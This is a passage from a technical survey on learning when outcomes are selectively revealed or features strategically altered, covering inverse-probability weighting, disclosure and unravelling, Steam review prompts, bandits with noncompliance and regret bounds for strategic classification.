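A learner that knows the two probabilities can remove the bias by giving each revealed outcome a weight of 1 divided by the probability that someone with that outcome reveals it. Each revealed 1 stands for 1/0.8 = 1.25 people and each revealed 0 for 1/0.2 = 5 people. The 400 ones and the 100 zeros each count as 500 people, so the weighted average is 0.5. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, and one standard version goes back to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. The algorithms for feedback graphs and for buying data use the same correction, but in those settings the learner sets the probabilities.

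The correction makes the estimate noisier. Zhao (2026), in *Social Learning with Selective Sampling*, gives a formula for the extra noise in a closely related problem. If a share s of t people have a certain outcome and each reveals it with probability q, the estimate of s has a variance of

s(1 − q) / (tq)

around the true share among those t people. With 1,000 patients, the typical error is 0.011 if the app estimates the share of ones from the revealed ones, and 0.045 if it estimates the share of zeros from the revealed zeros. The app should therefore count the ones, divide by 0.8 and treat everyone else as a zero. This method works even if nobody ever reveals a zero. Including the ordinary chance variation in who arrives, regret over a million rounds is about 5.4, compared with 3.6 if everyone revealed their outcome and 90,000 without the correction.

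Regret grows linearly again if the assumed probabilities are wrong. If the app uses 0.75 as the probability that patients reveal a 1, when the true probability is 0.8, its estimate settles at 0.533. The squared error is 0.0011 per round, which adds up to about 1,100 over a million rounds.

Sometimes the learner can estimate the reporting probabilities from its own records. Suppose that patients under 60 take 10 days to recover on average and older patients take 30, with equal numbers in each group. If 80% of the younger patients report and 20% of the older ones do, the average report is 14 days, although the true average is 20. Because the app also knows the ages of patients who don't report, it can calculate each group's reporting rate and weight each report by the inverse of that rate. This gives 20 days, provided that within each age group the decision to report does not depend on recovery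 time, which is the missing-at-random assumption.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, use this approach to measure how accurate and how fair algorithms can be when outcomes are observed only for some people. For example, a court learns whether a defendant reoffends only if it grants bail. Under the missing-at-random assumption, and if people with any given characteristics have some chance of being observed, they can estimate the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. However, they can't confirm the assumption from the records. If older patients who recover slowly are less likely to report than those who recover quickly, the weighted average is still too low, and the app's data wouldn't show it.

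### When the probabilities are unknown

In the first example, the app records that 40% of patients reveal a 1, 10% reveal a 0 and 50% reveal nothing. Very different populations could produce this record, and the app can't distinguish between them without outside knowledge.

| True share of ones | Chance of revealing a 1 | Chance of revealing a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% |
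| 0.8 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 100% |

The share of ones could be as low as 0.4, if every silent patient has a 0, or as high as 0.9, if every silent patient has a 1. Data from more patients would let us estimate both limits more precisely but would not bring them closer together, because the distance between them always equals the share of people who stay silent.

To minimize its worst possible error, an app should predict 0.65, the middle of the range, which is at most 0.25 from the truth. No method can guarantee a smaller error, because the record looks the same whether the true share is 0.4 or 0.9. Regret over a million rounds is therefore at least 62,500 in at least one of these cases.

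Getting answers from people who had not responded narrows the worst-case range. In the Dutch hernia clinic, the answers that doctors helped patients give would have narrowed that range from 37 percentage points to 13 for any yes-or-no question on the form.

Assumptions can narrow the range too, but a wrong one can exclude the true share. Assuming that patients with a 1 are at least as likely to report as those with a 0 shrinks the range to between 0.4 and 0.8. Also assuming that they are at most twice as likely narrows it to between 0.67 and 0.8. In the example they are four times as likely, so the true share of 0.5 falls outside this last range.

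A wide range can still be enough to make a decision. An insurer that would cover a treatment if at least a third of patients were back at work within a month could approve it on this record, because the lowest possible share is 0.4. Liu and colleagues, following Manski (1989), apply the same reasoning to algorithms. They show how to test, for particular measures of accuracy and fairness, whether an existing algorithm could be among the best available for some possible set of missing outcomes. If it could not, they construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. A learner can also retrain to limit its worst loss over such a range, as some work on performative prediction does.

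### Silence as evidence

In the examples so far, people reveal their outcomes with fixed probabilities. If the learner's prediction affects them, they may instead base that decision on how the learner will treat them if they don't reveal their outcomes.

Suppose each person knows their own score and the learner doesn't, and scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each person wants a high prediction, as a job applicant or borrower would. They can prove their score at a cost of 0.1, for instance by paying for a certified test, and the learner then predicts that score. The table compares three ways of treating people who don't prove their score.

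| Prediction for silent people | Who reveals | True average of silent people | Average squared error over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own true average | Everyone above 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0007 |
| The average of the whole population, 0.5 | Everyone above 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.042 |
| The average of those who revealed | Nobody | 0.5 | 0.29 |

In the top row, the learner interprets silence correctly. If everyone who scores below some cutoff x stays silent, silent people average x/2. A person at the cutoff gets x − 0.1 by revealing and x/2 by staying silent. These are equal at x = 0.2, so silent people score 0.1 on average.

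In the bottom row, the learner assumes that silent people are like those who reveal. If everyone reveals at first, the average is 0.5. People below 0.6 then stop revealing because they do better by staying silent. The average among those who still reveal rises to 0.8, so everyone below 0.9 stops too. The average is now 0.95, and even a person with a perfect score would get only 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 by revealing. Everyone therefore stays silent and gets a prediction of 0.95, although the true average is 0.5.

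Interpreting silence correctly makes predictions far more accurate, but it doesn't benefit people as a group. The average prediction in the top row is 0.5, the same as the average score, and 80% of people pay 0.1 to reveal their scores so that they aren't mistaken for someone with a lower score. If nobody could reveal and everyone got a prediction of 0.5, those people would avoid this cost.

People may also stay silent for reasons unrelated to their scores, such as privacy. Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2022), in *I Prefer Not To Say*, study models that use optional data, such as data from a health insurer's fitness app. In one test on criminal justice records, they simulated people withholding their number of past offences, with a probability that depended on the number. A model that could learn from the missing values gave a favourable prediction to 33% of those who withheld it, compared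 with 51% for a model that never used this information.

Their remedy is to add a second copy of every complete record to the training data, with the optional entry left blank. The blank then no longer carries information, and the share of favourable predictions returned to 51%. This reduces accuracy somewhat. When they simulated people who withheld the number only if this helped them, the remedy's error rate was 41%, compared with 37% for the model that learned from the gaps and 43% for the one without the optional data. They prove that the remedy gives the lowest possible error if the law requires an insurer to charge silent customers the ordinary premium and customers share data only when this lowers their own premium. The remedy corresponds to the middle row of the table.

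### The unravelling argument

If revealing is free, almost nobody can gain from silence. Suppose nobody reveals at first, so silent people get a prediction of 0.5. Everyone above 0.5 would do better by revealing. Once they do, silent people average 0.25, so everyone above 0.25 reveals too. The cutoff halves at each step and is below 0.001 after ten steps. Grossman and Milgrom published versions of this unravelling argument in 1981, and economists have used it to explain why a seller might disclose a product's faults without being forced to.

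The argument works only if people can prove what they reveal. In *Learning with Conflicts of Interest*, Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues (2026) study a user who describes their data to a learner that cannot check the description. The user wants the model's parameter to be higher than the learner's ideal by a fixed amount b. When the ideal is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, descriptions can convey information only if b is below 1/4. With b = 0.1, the user can credibly say only whether the ideal is above or below 0.3, and the learner then chooses 0.65 or 0.15. When the ideal is exactly 0.3, the user wants 0.4, which is equally far from both choices, so nobody gains by lying. In the example with scores, people always want the highest prediction, so without proof everyone would claim a score of 1 and the claims would convey no information.

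Full disclosure also depends on knowing that everyone can prove their score. Suppose revealing is free but 10% of people have no way to prove their score. Silence could then come from someone with a high score, so silent people get a prediction of 0.24, and anyone who could prove a score below 0.24 stays silent too. If half of people can't prove their score, the cutoff rises to 0.41.

Finally, the learner must be suspicious enough when people don't reveal their outcomes. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested this with 414 students at two New York universities. A sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow, and then saw some balls drawn from it at random. Each ball was labeled A, B, C or D. A was the best evidence for red, since 45% of the balls in a red urn were labeled A, compared with 10% in a yellow one. The sender could show some of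 the balls to a receiver, who guessed the probability that the urn was red. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more for high ones. Students played 30 rounds, changing partners after each one, and the analysis uses the last 15, after they had had time to learn.

In two of the six versions, senders could show every ball they had drawn. They showed about 65% of them, although theory predicts at least 73% to 78%. Receivers who saw nothing guessed 10 to 15 percentage points higher than the best guess given how senders actually behaved. So unravelling was incomplete, and senders who hid bad evidence benefited.

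In the other versions, senders had 10 or 50 balls and could show only one or three. They almost always showed as many as they could, and they picked their best balls. With 50 balls, even a yellow urn produces at least one A more than 99% of the time. If every sender showed their best ball, a single A would be almost no evidence about the urn, and the right guess would be about 50%. Receivers who saw an A guessed 82% on average when the sender had drawn only one ball, which is correct, and 64% when the sender had drawn 50. They adjusted for the selection, but not enough. Across all the messages in the 50-ball versions, their guesses were 10 to 12 points too high.

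Some senders refused to mislead. In the version where senders had 50 balls and showed three, 17% of them showed their best balls when the urn was red but often showed their worst when it was yellow. This made their messages more informative than theory predicts. It also weakens the case for compulsory disclosure, because some senders with a yellow urn conveyed the truth by hiding a good ball. In a simulation of the version with a single ball, forcing senders to show it raised the correlation between the guess and the colour of the urn from 0.32 to at most 0.34.

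### Learning from reviews

Online reviews combine both kinds of selection, because people decide whether to buy a product and then whether to review it. Suppose fans of a genre like a good game 95% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time, while other players like a good game 70% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time. If only fans buy the bad game, the good game's buyers are half fans and half others, and every buyer leaves a review, then the bad game gets 90% positive reviews and the good game 82.5%, so someone who chooses by the score will pick the bad game.

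Acemoglu and co-authors analysed this kind of selection in a 2022 paper on learning from reviews. As Zhao describes it, buyers who see the full review history can work out what earlier buyers believed and so account for who was buying at the time. Buyers who see only a summary can still learn if the distributions of reviews for good and bad products differ enough to tell apart.

Selection can also slow learning. In the example, fans' reviews of good and bad games differ by only 5 percentage points, while other players' reviews differ by 30. By the counting argument, it takes on the order of 28 reviews from fans to tell a good game from a bad one, but only about three from other players. A game with a poor reputation may sell only to fans, so the only reviews that could correct its reputation are the least informative ones.

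Zhao studies a more general version in which people choose one after another, each using some private information and a partial record of earlier choices. For example, a platform might display purchases more often than decisions not to buy. Zhao proves that people who know the display rule can still eventually make the best choice, under fairly mild conditions. If the platform displays every purchase and never displays a decision not to buy, a gap in the record shows that someone didn't buy, so no information is lost. If people see only the total for each choice, they can correct the totals by inverse-probability weighting, as long as the display probabilities stay the same over time. If the probabilities change, this method fails because a large total could mean either that many people made that choice or that the platform displayed it more often.

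The result depends on people knowing the rule exactly. Zhao proves that for any margin of error, however small, there is a true rule and a mistaken belief within that margin for which learning fails, even though people would learn if they correctly understood either rule. Suppose the platform displays 99.9% of purchases but people believe it displays all of them. Whenever a purchase is missing, the next person takes the gap as proof that the previous person didn't buy, and sometimes makes the wrong choice as a result. The proof shows that these mistakes continue however long the process runs, but not that they are common, and a tiny error about the rule may do only a little harm.

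People may also hide their experiences to help others. Bénabou and Vellodi (2025), in *(Pro-)Social Learning and Strategic Disclosure*, assume that people choose selfishly what to try but want to help others when they decide whether to report. Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara can visit a new café in turn. A visit costs 0.5 and is worth 1 if the café is good and 0 if it is bad, so it is worthwhile if the café has at least a 50% chance of being good. Anna has a mediocre meal and now puts the chance at 45%. If she says so, Ben and Clara both stay away. If she says nothing, Ben still goes. Assume for simplicity that his visit reveals whether the café is good and that he reports the result. Ben's expected loss is 0.05, but Clara now goes only if the café is good, so her expected gain is 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225. Anna therefore keeps quiet. If her meal had been so bad that she put the chance at 10%, Ben's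 expected loss would be 0.4 and Clara's expected gain only 0.05, so Anna would report it.

In this example Anna hides her experience if she puts the chance between a third and a half. She reports anything better, because reporting it does no harm, and anything worse, because a second try isn't worth it. Bénabou and Vellodi prove that this pattern holds generally whenever staying silent leads someone to try again. Reports are then mostly very good or very bad, and silence is bad news on average. Unravelling doesn't occur, because Anna doesn't always want others to have the highest possible opinion of the café.

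Making it easier to leave feedback can increase this silence. If Ben could report only half the time, Clara would often have to decide without knowing what he found, so Anna's silence would be more likely to mislead her. Anna would then hide her experience only if she put the chance between 43% and 50%. As reporting gets easier, Ben is more likely to correct any wrong impression, so Anna is willing to hide worse meals. If nearly everyone can report, however, Ben knows that Anna's silence is probably deliberate, and it no longer persuades him to go. Bénabou and Vellodi prove that the range of hidden experiences first widens and then narrows as more people can report. They conclude that a platform may get less disclosure if it subsidises reviews. The total number of reviews could still rise, because more people could write them. The model has only three people and would be harder to solve with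 more, because Ben would then have his own reasons to hide what he found.

### What happens when a platform asks

In October 2019, Valve, which owns the games store Steam, began to prompt players to review games they had recently played. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Ask More, Hear Less*, studied 21.6 million reviews of 315 games. Valve doesn't publish when the prompt appears, but the number of reviews jumps at exactly three hours of play. Before the change, there were about as many reviews just above three hours as just below. Afterwards there were 4.25 times as many. Comparing the two sides of this threshold before and after the change separates the effect of the prompt from other trends.

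Chen and colleagues estimate that 96% of the reviews the prompt added just above three hours were positive, compared with 86% of reviews just below three hours. In a group of 271 games, the number of positive reviews per day rose 2.8-fold and the number of negative ones 1.25-fold, raising the share of positive reviews from about 82% to 91%. A shopper who took 91% to mean what it had meant before the change would overrate most games. Weights based on the old reviewing habits would be wrong for the same reason.

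Prompting players therefore didn't produce a representative sample. Bénabou and Vellodi cite evidence that people who leave no feedback have had worse experiences on average, which seems to contradict the Steam result. Both can be true, because players who disliked a game may have stopped before three hours and never seen the prompt.

The prompt also made the score slower to react. Chen and colleagues compared the score with reviews from players with less than two hours of play, who didn't get this prompt. Before the change, when the positive share of these early reviews moved by 10 points in a month, the share among players just above three hours moved by about 7 points. Afterwards it moved by about 2, while the share among players just below three hours still moved by about 6. A label such as "Very Positive", applied to reviews just above the threshold, would have dropped in 42% of downturns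 before the change and 12% afterwards.

Other evidence is more favourable to the prompt. Games' rankings by score agreed with professional critics about as well just after the change as before, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.42 when each game had 50 reviews. Compared with reviews just below three hours, the larger stream of reviews showed no detectable loss of information about downturns, because the extra volume made up for each review's weaker response. When developers publicly admitted a serious problem, such as an outage, the overall score still fell by 2.9 points, compared with 1.0 before the change, although only 25 such cases after the change were usable.

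### Randomised encouragement

Valve showed its prompt to everyone who reached the threshold, so Chen and colleagues had to estimate what would have happened without it. Random prompts make the comparison simpler. Suppose the health app sends a reminder to half of its patients, chosen at random. Without a reminder, 40% report their recovery time, with an average of 14 days. With one, 60% report, with an average of 16 days. Chance alone decides who gets a reminder, so the two halves are alike, and the extra 20% must be people whom the reminder persuaded. Their average recovery time is

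(0.6 × 16 − 0.4 × 14) / 0.2 = 20 days

This calculation gives information about patients who report only when reminded, without assuming that they resemble those who report anyway, but it gives none about the 40% who don't report even with a reminder. If recovery can take anywhere from 0 to 60 days, the reminder narrows the worst-case range for the average over all patients from 5.6–41.6 days to 9.6–33.6 days. To narrow it further, the app needs a stronger nudge, such as a payment.

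The reminder must change only whether people report, not how they recover. If it also prompted patients to do their exercises and so shortened every recovery by a day, the average among those who report would be 15 days instead of 16, and the formula would give 17 days instead of 20. The calculation also assumes that nobody who would report without a reminder would refuse with one. Finally, the reminder must have a reasonably strong effect on reporting. If it raised the reporting rate by 2 percentage points instead of 20, any error in the formula's numerator would be multiplied by 50 instead of 5, so the app would need about 100 times as many patients for the same precision.

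The same method can estimate what opting in does to people. *Adaptive Experimentation When You Can't Experiment* (Zhao, Jun and colleagues, 2024) considers an online service with several membership levels. The service can't assign people to a level, and people who choose one may differ from those who don't, so a direct comparison can be biased. It can instead offer coupons at random. If a coupon raises the share of people who join from 20% to 50% and average spending from $100 to $103, membership adds 3/0.3 = 10 dollars for the people the coupon persuaded to join. Imbens and Angrist named this figure the local average treatment effect in the 1990s. It applies to everyone only if the effect is the same for everyone, as Zhao and colleagues assume.

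In one example, a bandit algorithm can go wrong if it ignores that people don't always follow its recommendations. There are six levels, which are worth 1, −0.95, 0, 0.45, 0.95 and 0.99 if people use them. People tend to choose the level that the service recommends, but about 20% choose a higher one and another 20% a lower one, where such a level exists. Level 1 is the best, but recommending it sends about 19% of people to level 2, so the average result is about 0.62. Recommending level 6 gives about 0.98, since level 5 is almost as good. A standard algorithm that tracks the results of its recommendations therefore concentrates on level 6 and may never collect enough data on level 1. In 100 simulations, a method that chose its recommendations to estimate the value of each level found the best one much more often.

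Whether the standard algorithm made a mistake depends on the service's goal. *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?* (Della Penna, 2026) distinguishes finding the best recommendation from finding the best treatment. Level 6 is the right answer if the service will only make recommendations, but if it will later be able to assign people to levels, it needs to know that level 1 is best.

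Recommendations can do better than any direct assignment. In Della Penna's example, two treatments each work for half of the patients, and a doctor can tell which patient needs which, but the learner cannot. Advising the doctor to use their own judgement works for every patient, while assigning either treatment to everyone works for half of them. Here the treatment effect varies between patients and is linked to which treatment they receive, so random recommendations would not in general identify the effect of a treatment on the whole population.

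The regret also depends on the choice of target. According to Della Penna, Kallus proved that standard bandit algorithms can't in general achieve sublinear regret against the best treatment when people may not follow recommendations. Della Penna's own algorithm makes all recommendations equally often until it can tell which is best. It estimates treatment effects only when the recommendations have influenced enough people for a stable estimate. Otherwise it reports the full range of possible values, as a learner with unknown reveal probabilities would have to do.

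## Strategic classification: changing one's features, or staying out

In strategic classification, a learner announces a rule for making decisions about people, and those who want a favourable decision change their features to get it. Hardt and co-authors introduced the problem in 2016. A loan applicant might open extra credit cards to raise their credit score without becoming any more likely to repay. A job applicant might add keywords to a CV in white text, which screening software reads but a recruiter doesn't notice. People can also respond by not applying or by going to another provider, and the learner then gets no data from them.

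### How people respond to a classifier

In the basic version, each round has four steps.

1. The learner announces a classifier, a rule that labels every possible set of features as positive or negative.
2. An individual arrives with true features and a true label, such as whether they would repay a loan.
3. The individual makes the cheapest change of features that gets them a positive decision. If no affordable change would do so, they change nothing.
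4. The learner sees the features as the individual presents them, makes its decision and then finds out the true label.

When people change their features, they change what the learner sees but not their true label. Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose true credit score is at least 600, and anyone can raise the score the lender sees by up to 20 points. If the lender announces a cutoff of 600, it will approve everyone with a true score of 580 or more. If it announces 620, people with true scores between 600 and 620 raise the score it sees to exactly 620, people above 620 do nothing, and people below 600 can't reach the cutoff. The lender then makes the same decisions as if it could see the true scores.

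This correction works because everyone can raise their score by the same amount. If some applicants could add 40 points and others none, a cutoff of 620 would accept people with a true score of 580 from the first group and reject people with 610 from the second.

Some researchers represent a person's features as a point in space, which the person can move a distance of at most δ. Others use a manipulation graph, which has a point for each possible set of features and a line between two points if someone can move from one to the other. Δ is the largest number of lines at any point.

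### Altering what the learner sees, or withholding it

Someone who alters their features still takes part, so the learner gets a complete but partly false record. If they opt out instead, the learner knows that data is missing. The lender can't tell an altered score of 620 from a true one, but it knows the true score is between 600 and 620, whereas a withheld outcome could be anything.

The more important difference is that a learner in strategic classification can always remove the incentive to alter features by announcing that it will approve everyone. It then sees true features for as long as the rule lasts, though it loses money on the unqualified people it approves. No announcement by the health app would make every patient report. Several regret bounds for strategic classification rely on approving everyone in some rounds, so they do not carry over to selective feedback.

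### Regret when people respond

Ordinary regret compares the learner with the best fixed classifier on the data it recorded. This can be misleading here, because people would have presented different features to a different classifier. Stackelberg regret takes this into account. Its name comes from games in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds. It is the learner's total loss minus

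the smallest total loss of any fixed classifier h, if every individual had responded to h

The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. An example in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) shows this, although the paper uses it for another purpose and the comparison here is only an illustration. Suppose there are ten certificates, and an applicant without one can get any one of them. Each of ten candidate classifiers approves only the holders of one particular certificate.

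In one case, every applicant is qualified but has no certificate, and the learner rejects everyone, so nobody gets one. On the recorded features, all ten candidate rules would also have rejected everyone, so ordinary regret is zero. But if the learner had announced any of the ten, applicants would have got the certificate it required and the learner would have correctly approved them. Stackelberg regret is therefore T.

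In the other case, every applicant is unqualified and starts with no certificate, and the learner always approves holders of certificate 1. Every applicant gets that certificate, so the learner is wrong every time. The classifier that approves holders of certificate 2 would have rejected them all on the recorded features, so ordinary regret is T. But if the learner had announced that classifier, every applicant would have got certificate 2. None of the ten candidate classifiers would have done better, so Stackelberg regret is zero.

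A learner that tried to minimise ordinary regret would keep switching to classifiers that look good only until people respond to them. But computing Stackelberg regret requires knowing how people would have responded to classifiers the learner never used.

### Between bandit and full feedback

Unlike a bandit learner, the learner in strategic classification can sometimes work out the loss of every candidate classifier, including those it didn't use. If it rejects someone, that person had no way to get a positive decision and so didn't change anything. The learner therefore sees their true features and can work out how they would have responded to each candidate. The same is true if it approves someone and would also have approved them at every point they could have come from. In other cases, it can't tell whether the person changed their features. For example, someone approved for holding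 certificate 1 may have had it all along or may have just got it.

This gap in the feedback can defeat a standard method. When some candidate classifier is perfect, a learner with full feedback can follow the majority of the remaining candidates and discard those that turn out to be wrong. With 1,000 candidates, it makes at most about ten mistakes. In the certificate example, only one candidate in ten approves any given certificate, so the majority rejects everyone. The learner therefore wrongly rejects a qualified applicant who arrives without a certificate. Every candidate would have classified this person correctly, so the learner can't discard any of them and repeats the mistake whenever such a person arrives.

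Ahmadi and colleagues solve this by lowering the bar. Their learner approves any set of features that at least a share 1/(Δ + 2) of the remaining candidates approve. Each mistake then eliminates at least that share:

- If the learner wrongly approves someone, all the candidates that approve the presented features are wrong, and they make up at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the total.
- If it wrongly rejects someone, that person could have presented at most Δ + 1 sets of features, and each had the support of less than 1/(Δ + 2) of the candidates. So more than 1/(Δ + 2) of the candidates approve none of them and are also wrong.

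The learner makes at most (Δ + 2) ln N mistakes, where N is the number of candidates. With Δ = 10 and 1,000 candidates, the bound is about 83. Ahmadi and colleagues also prove that in some problems an adversary can force any learner that doesn't randomise to make at least Δ − 1 mistakes.

The learner can do much worse if no candidate is perfect. In the certificate example, an adversary that sees the classifier before choosing the next applicant can make the learner wrong in every round, while at most one of the ten candidates is wrong in each round. Some candidate is therefore wrong in at most a tenth of the rounds. Over a million rounds, a learner that doesn't randomise has regret of at least 900,000.

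### How randomising helps

Randomising helps if the learner announces which classifier it drew before people respond. Suppose the learner picks one of the ten certificates at random in each round and announces the pick. A qualified applicant without a certificate gets that certificate, and the learner approves them. An unqualified applicant who already has a certificate, and can't switch directly to another, has only a one-in-ten chance of approval.

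If the learner publishes only the odds, the qualified applicant has to guess which certificate to get and has only a 10% chance of approval. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that when people respond to the odds and changing features is free, an adversary can force even a learner that chooses the odds well to be wrong at least half the time, and the regret is again linear.

When the learner announces its pick, sublinear regret is possible. The table compares the known bounds for a million rounds and 1,000 candidates, omitting constants. The first three bounds come from work by Ahmadi and colleagues that first appeared in 2023. The last comes from *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026).

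| Method | Adversary | Growth of regret | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bandit algorithm | Reacts to earlier rounds | √(T N ln N) | 83,000 |
| Approve everyone in one random round per block | Fixes the sequence in advance | T^(2/3) (ln N)^(1/3) | 19,000 |
| Approve everyone in random rounds | Reacts to earlier rounds | T^(3/4) (ln(TN))^(1/4) | 67,000 |
| Approve everyone in random rounds and also learn from rejections | Reacts to earlier rounds | √(T ln N) | 2,600 |

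The bandit algorithm treats each classifier as a separate action and doesn't use what the learner could infer about the others. The next two methods occasionally approve everyone, which reveals people's true features and lets the learner compute the loss of every candidate classifier. These rounds add a lot of regret, so the learner can use only a few of them.

Hutton and colleagues' learner also approves everyone occasionally, in about 2,600 of the million rounds in the example. In the other rounds, it draws a candidate at random, giving more weight to those that have done well. It updates the weights after every rejection and after every round in which it approved everyone. It divides each loss by the probability of seeing it, as the algorithm for feedback graphs does.

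Rejections provide enough information because the learner only needs to compare each candidate classifier with approving everyone. If a candidate would have approved the person, there is no difference to measure. If it would have rejected them, it makes one fewer mistake when the person is unqualified and one more when they are qualified. The learner finds out which when it rejects the person itself, and it does this about as often as it relies on the candidates that would reject them. This is similar to apple tasting, but with acceptance and rejection reversed.

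The √(T ln N) rate is the same as the rate with full information and non-strategic data. No method can improve on it by more than a constant factor, because the strategic problem includes the case in which nobody can change their features.

The learner gets this rate only because it can approve everyone, a rule that usually isn't one of the candidates. Hutton and colleagues prove that a learner restricted to the candidates can have much higher regret. With 100,000 candidates and a million rounds, the bound rises from about 3,400 to about 103,000, again ignoring constants.

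They also show that if a perfect classifier exists, randomising helps only in shorter runs. Suppose the candidate classifiers have a Littlestone dimension of 1 and Δ is 1,000. In the worst case, a learner that doesn't randomise makes on the order of 1,000 mistakes. Randomising can reduce this to about 260 over 10,000 rounds, but the advantage disappears after about a million rounds.

All these methods assume that the learner knows the manipulation graph. According to Hutton and colleagues, earlier work shows that without this knowledge the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to N.

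### Whether to reveal the classifier

Keeping a lending rule secret may not prevent manipulation, because applicants can still learn from past decisions, as students do when universities publish the previous year's admission cutoffs. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies people who respond to a weighted average of past classifiers. Each classifier gets γ times the weight of the one after it, so people respond almost entirely to the latest classifier when γ is close to 0, and give old classifiers nearly as much weight as new ones when γ is close to 1.

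Keeping the rule secret can make the learner's data harder to interpret. Suppose last year's cutoff was 620 and this year's is 640, but applicants know only last year's. An applicant with a true score of 605 raises it to 620, and the lender rejects them. When applicants know the rule, the lender can trust the features of everyone it rejects. Doing so here would lead it to conclude wrongly that 620 was the applicant's true score.

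Shao and colleagues measure this problem by k_in, the largest number of true positions that could lead to the same observed one. They show that even if people know the classifier, there can be k_in times as many mistakes when those who are bound to be rejected may change their features anyway. When people respond to past classifiers, mistakes increase by a factor of up to about k_in/(1 − γ), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is 50 for γ = 0.9 and k_in = 5. The factor k_in is unavoidable in some problems, and the factor 1/(1 − γ) is unavoidable in others.

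These are worst-case results for learners that don't randomise, in problems where a perfect classifier exists. They don't show that secrecy always makes things worse, and they don't apply if people have no idea what the rule is and so don't change their features. Ahmadi and colleagues cite work by Braverman and Garg in which, with only one feature, adding randomness to the rule or noise to the feature improves accuracy.

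### Strategic apple tasting

So far, the learner has seen everyone's true label. A real bank sees only whether the people it approved repay, and these are the people with a reason to alter their features. *Strategic Apple Tasting* combines this selective feedback with strategic changes to features. Each applicant has d features and can move them by a distance of at most δ. The bank's gain from approving someone is a linear function of their true features plus noise, and its gain from rejecting someone is a known constant, r₀.

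The paper's main algorithm works as follows.

1. The bank approves the first d applicants whatever their features, so they have no reason to alter them. It fits a linear regression to the results.
2. It raises the threshold for approval above r₀ by the largest amount that moving a distance δ could add to an applicant's predicted gain. This shifted policy prevents anyone whose true predicted gain is below r₀ from getting a loan.
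3. It checks each applicant it approves. If their predicted gain is strictly above the threshold, their features must be true, since people change no more than they need to. The bank adds this clean data point to its records.
4. If an applicant is exactly at the threshold, they may have altered their features. The bank approves them but leaves them out of its data.
5. It fits the regression again and goes on to the next applicant.

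In the credit score example, the bank would approve everyone who presents a score of at least 620 but learn only from those above 620. A regression of this kind has to discard the applicants at exactly 620 because, as the paper shows, the estimate converges to the wrong value if a constant share of the data contains altered features.

After the first d applicants, the algorithm never approves anyone just to gain information. A greedy bank can permanently reject a whole group after a few unlucky loans, but the paper rules this out by assuming that applicants' features vary in every direction. A group that shares no features with anyone else, as in Jiang and co-authors' example, would violate this assumption. The paper also assumes that the bank knows δ. If the bank overestimates δ, its estimate still converges, but its regret is higher.

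#### The three bounds

*Strategic Apple Tasting* measures strategic regret, which compares the bank's results with those the best policy would have achieved if everyone had presented their true features. Strategic regret is at least as large as Stackelberg regret, so any upper bound on it also applies to Stackelberg regret.

If applicants arrive at random, the main algorithm's regret grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors, but with a constant that increases exponentially with the number of features. The constant is large because clean data is scarce. If features are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, with r₀ = 0 and δ = 0.5, a direct calculation shows that about 33% of applicants provide clean data with two features, 6% with ten and 1% with twenty. The paper proves that no choice of linear policies can raise this share.

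A simpler method approves everyone at first, fits a rule that allows for altered features, and then never changes it. Its regret grows like d × T^(2/3). The paper's introduction puts the constant for the main algorithm at roughly (1 − δ)^(−d), which is 1,024 for ten features and δ = 0.5. The two bounds are then equal when

1,024 × √T = 10 × T^(2/3)

which gives T ≈ 10^12, ignoring logarithms and other constants. The more detailed bound in one of its theorems has a constant of d^(5/2)/(1 − δ)^(d/2), or about 10,100, which moves the crossover to about 10^18. Either way, no bank will ever have that many applicants, so the simpler method has the better guarantee in this example. A combined version starts with the simpler method and switches at the right time, so the bank doesn't need to know T in advance.

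The third bound covers the case where an adversary chooses the applicants. Methods based on regression then have linear regret. The paper's algorithm instead draws a policy at random from a large grid in each round and updates only that policy, because it doesn't observe how the applicant would have responded to the others. Regret grows like T^((d+1)/(d+2)), which is T^(11/12) for ten features. This is sublinear, but halving the average regret per round takes about 4,000 times as many applicants. The grid also grows exponentially with d, so the algorithm is slow to run.

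#### Noisy labels

A person's outcome doesn't always match their features, because some people who look likely to repay will default. Zhao, Mao and Liang (2025), in *Online Strategic Classification With Noise and Partial Feedback*, study this problem when the learner sees labels only for the people it classifies as positive. They assume that a linear rule gives the right label for each set of features more often than not. The probability of a wrong label can vary with the features in any way, as long as it stays below a fixed limit (Massart noise). Their algorithm's classifiers converge to the best possible one, and its regret grows like √T, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The main bound in *Strategic Apple Tasting* has the same rate, but it applies to gains that are linear in the features rather than to yes-or-no labels.

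*The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (Balcan and Beyhaghi, 2025) studies a learner that can pay an expert to label anyone, but asks only about people it has rejected who are close to the boundary. The learner sees these people's true features, because they know that the change needed for a positive decision isn't worth it to them. When true features are spread evenly over a d-dimensional ball, the learner needs on the order of d ln(1/ε) labels, ignoring further logarithmic factors, to get within ε of the best classifier's error. Reducing ε from 1% to 0.01% therefore only about doubles the number of labels. This also works if some labels don't fit any linear rule, as long as their share is small compared with ε.

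A bank can't use this method if it can only learn whether someone would repay by lending to them. An employer could use it if it could interview some of the people its software rejected.

### Staying out

An applicant who can't change their features can still decide whether to apply. This is the choice in Horowitz and co-authors' model of hiring, in which a group applies only if its published precision is at least c, the cost of the test that follows the screen. Precision alone decides this because a candidate's expected gain is

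(probability of passing the screen) × (precision − c)

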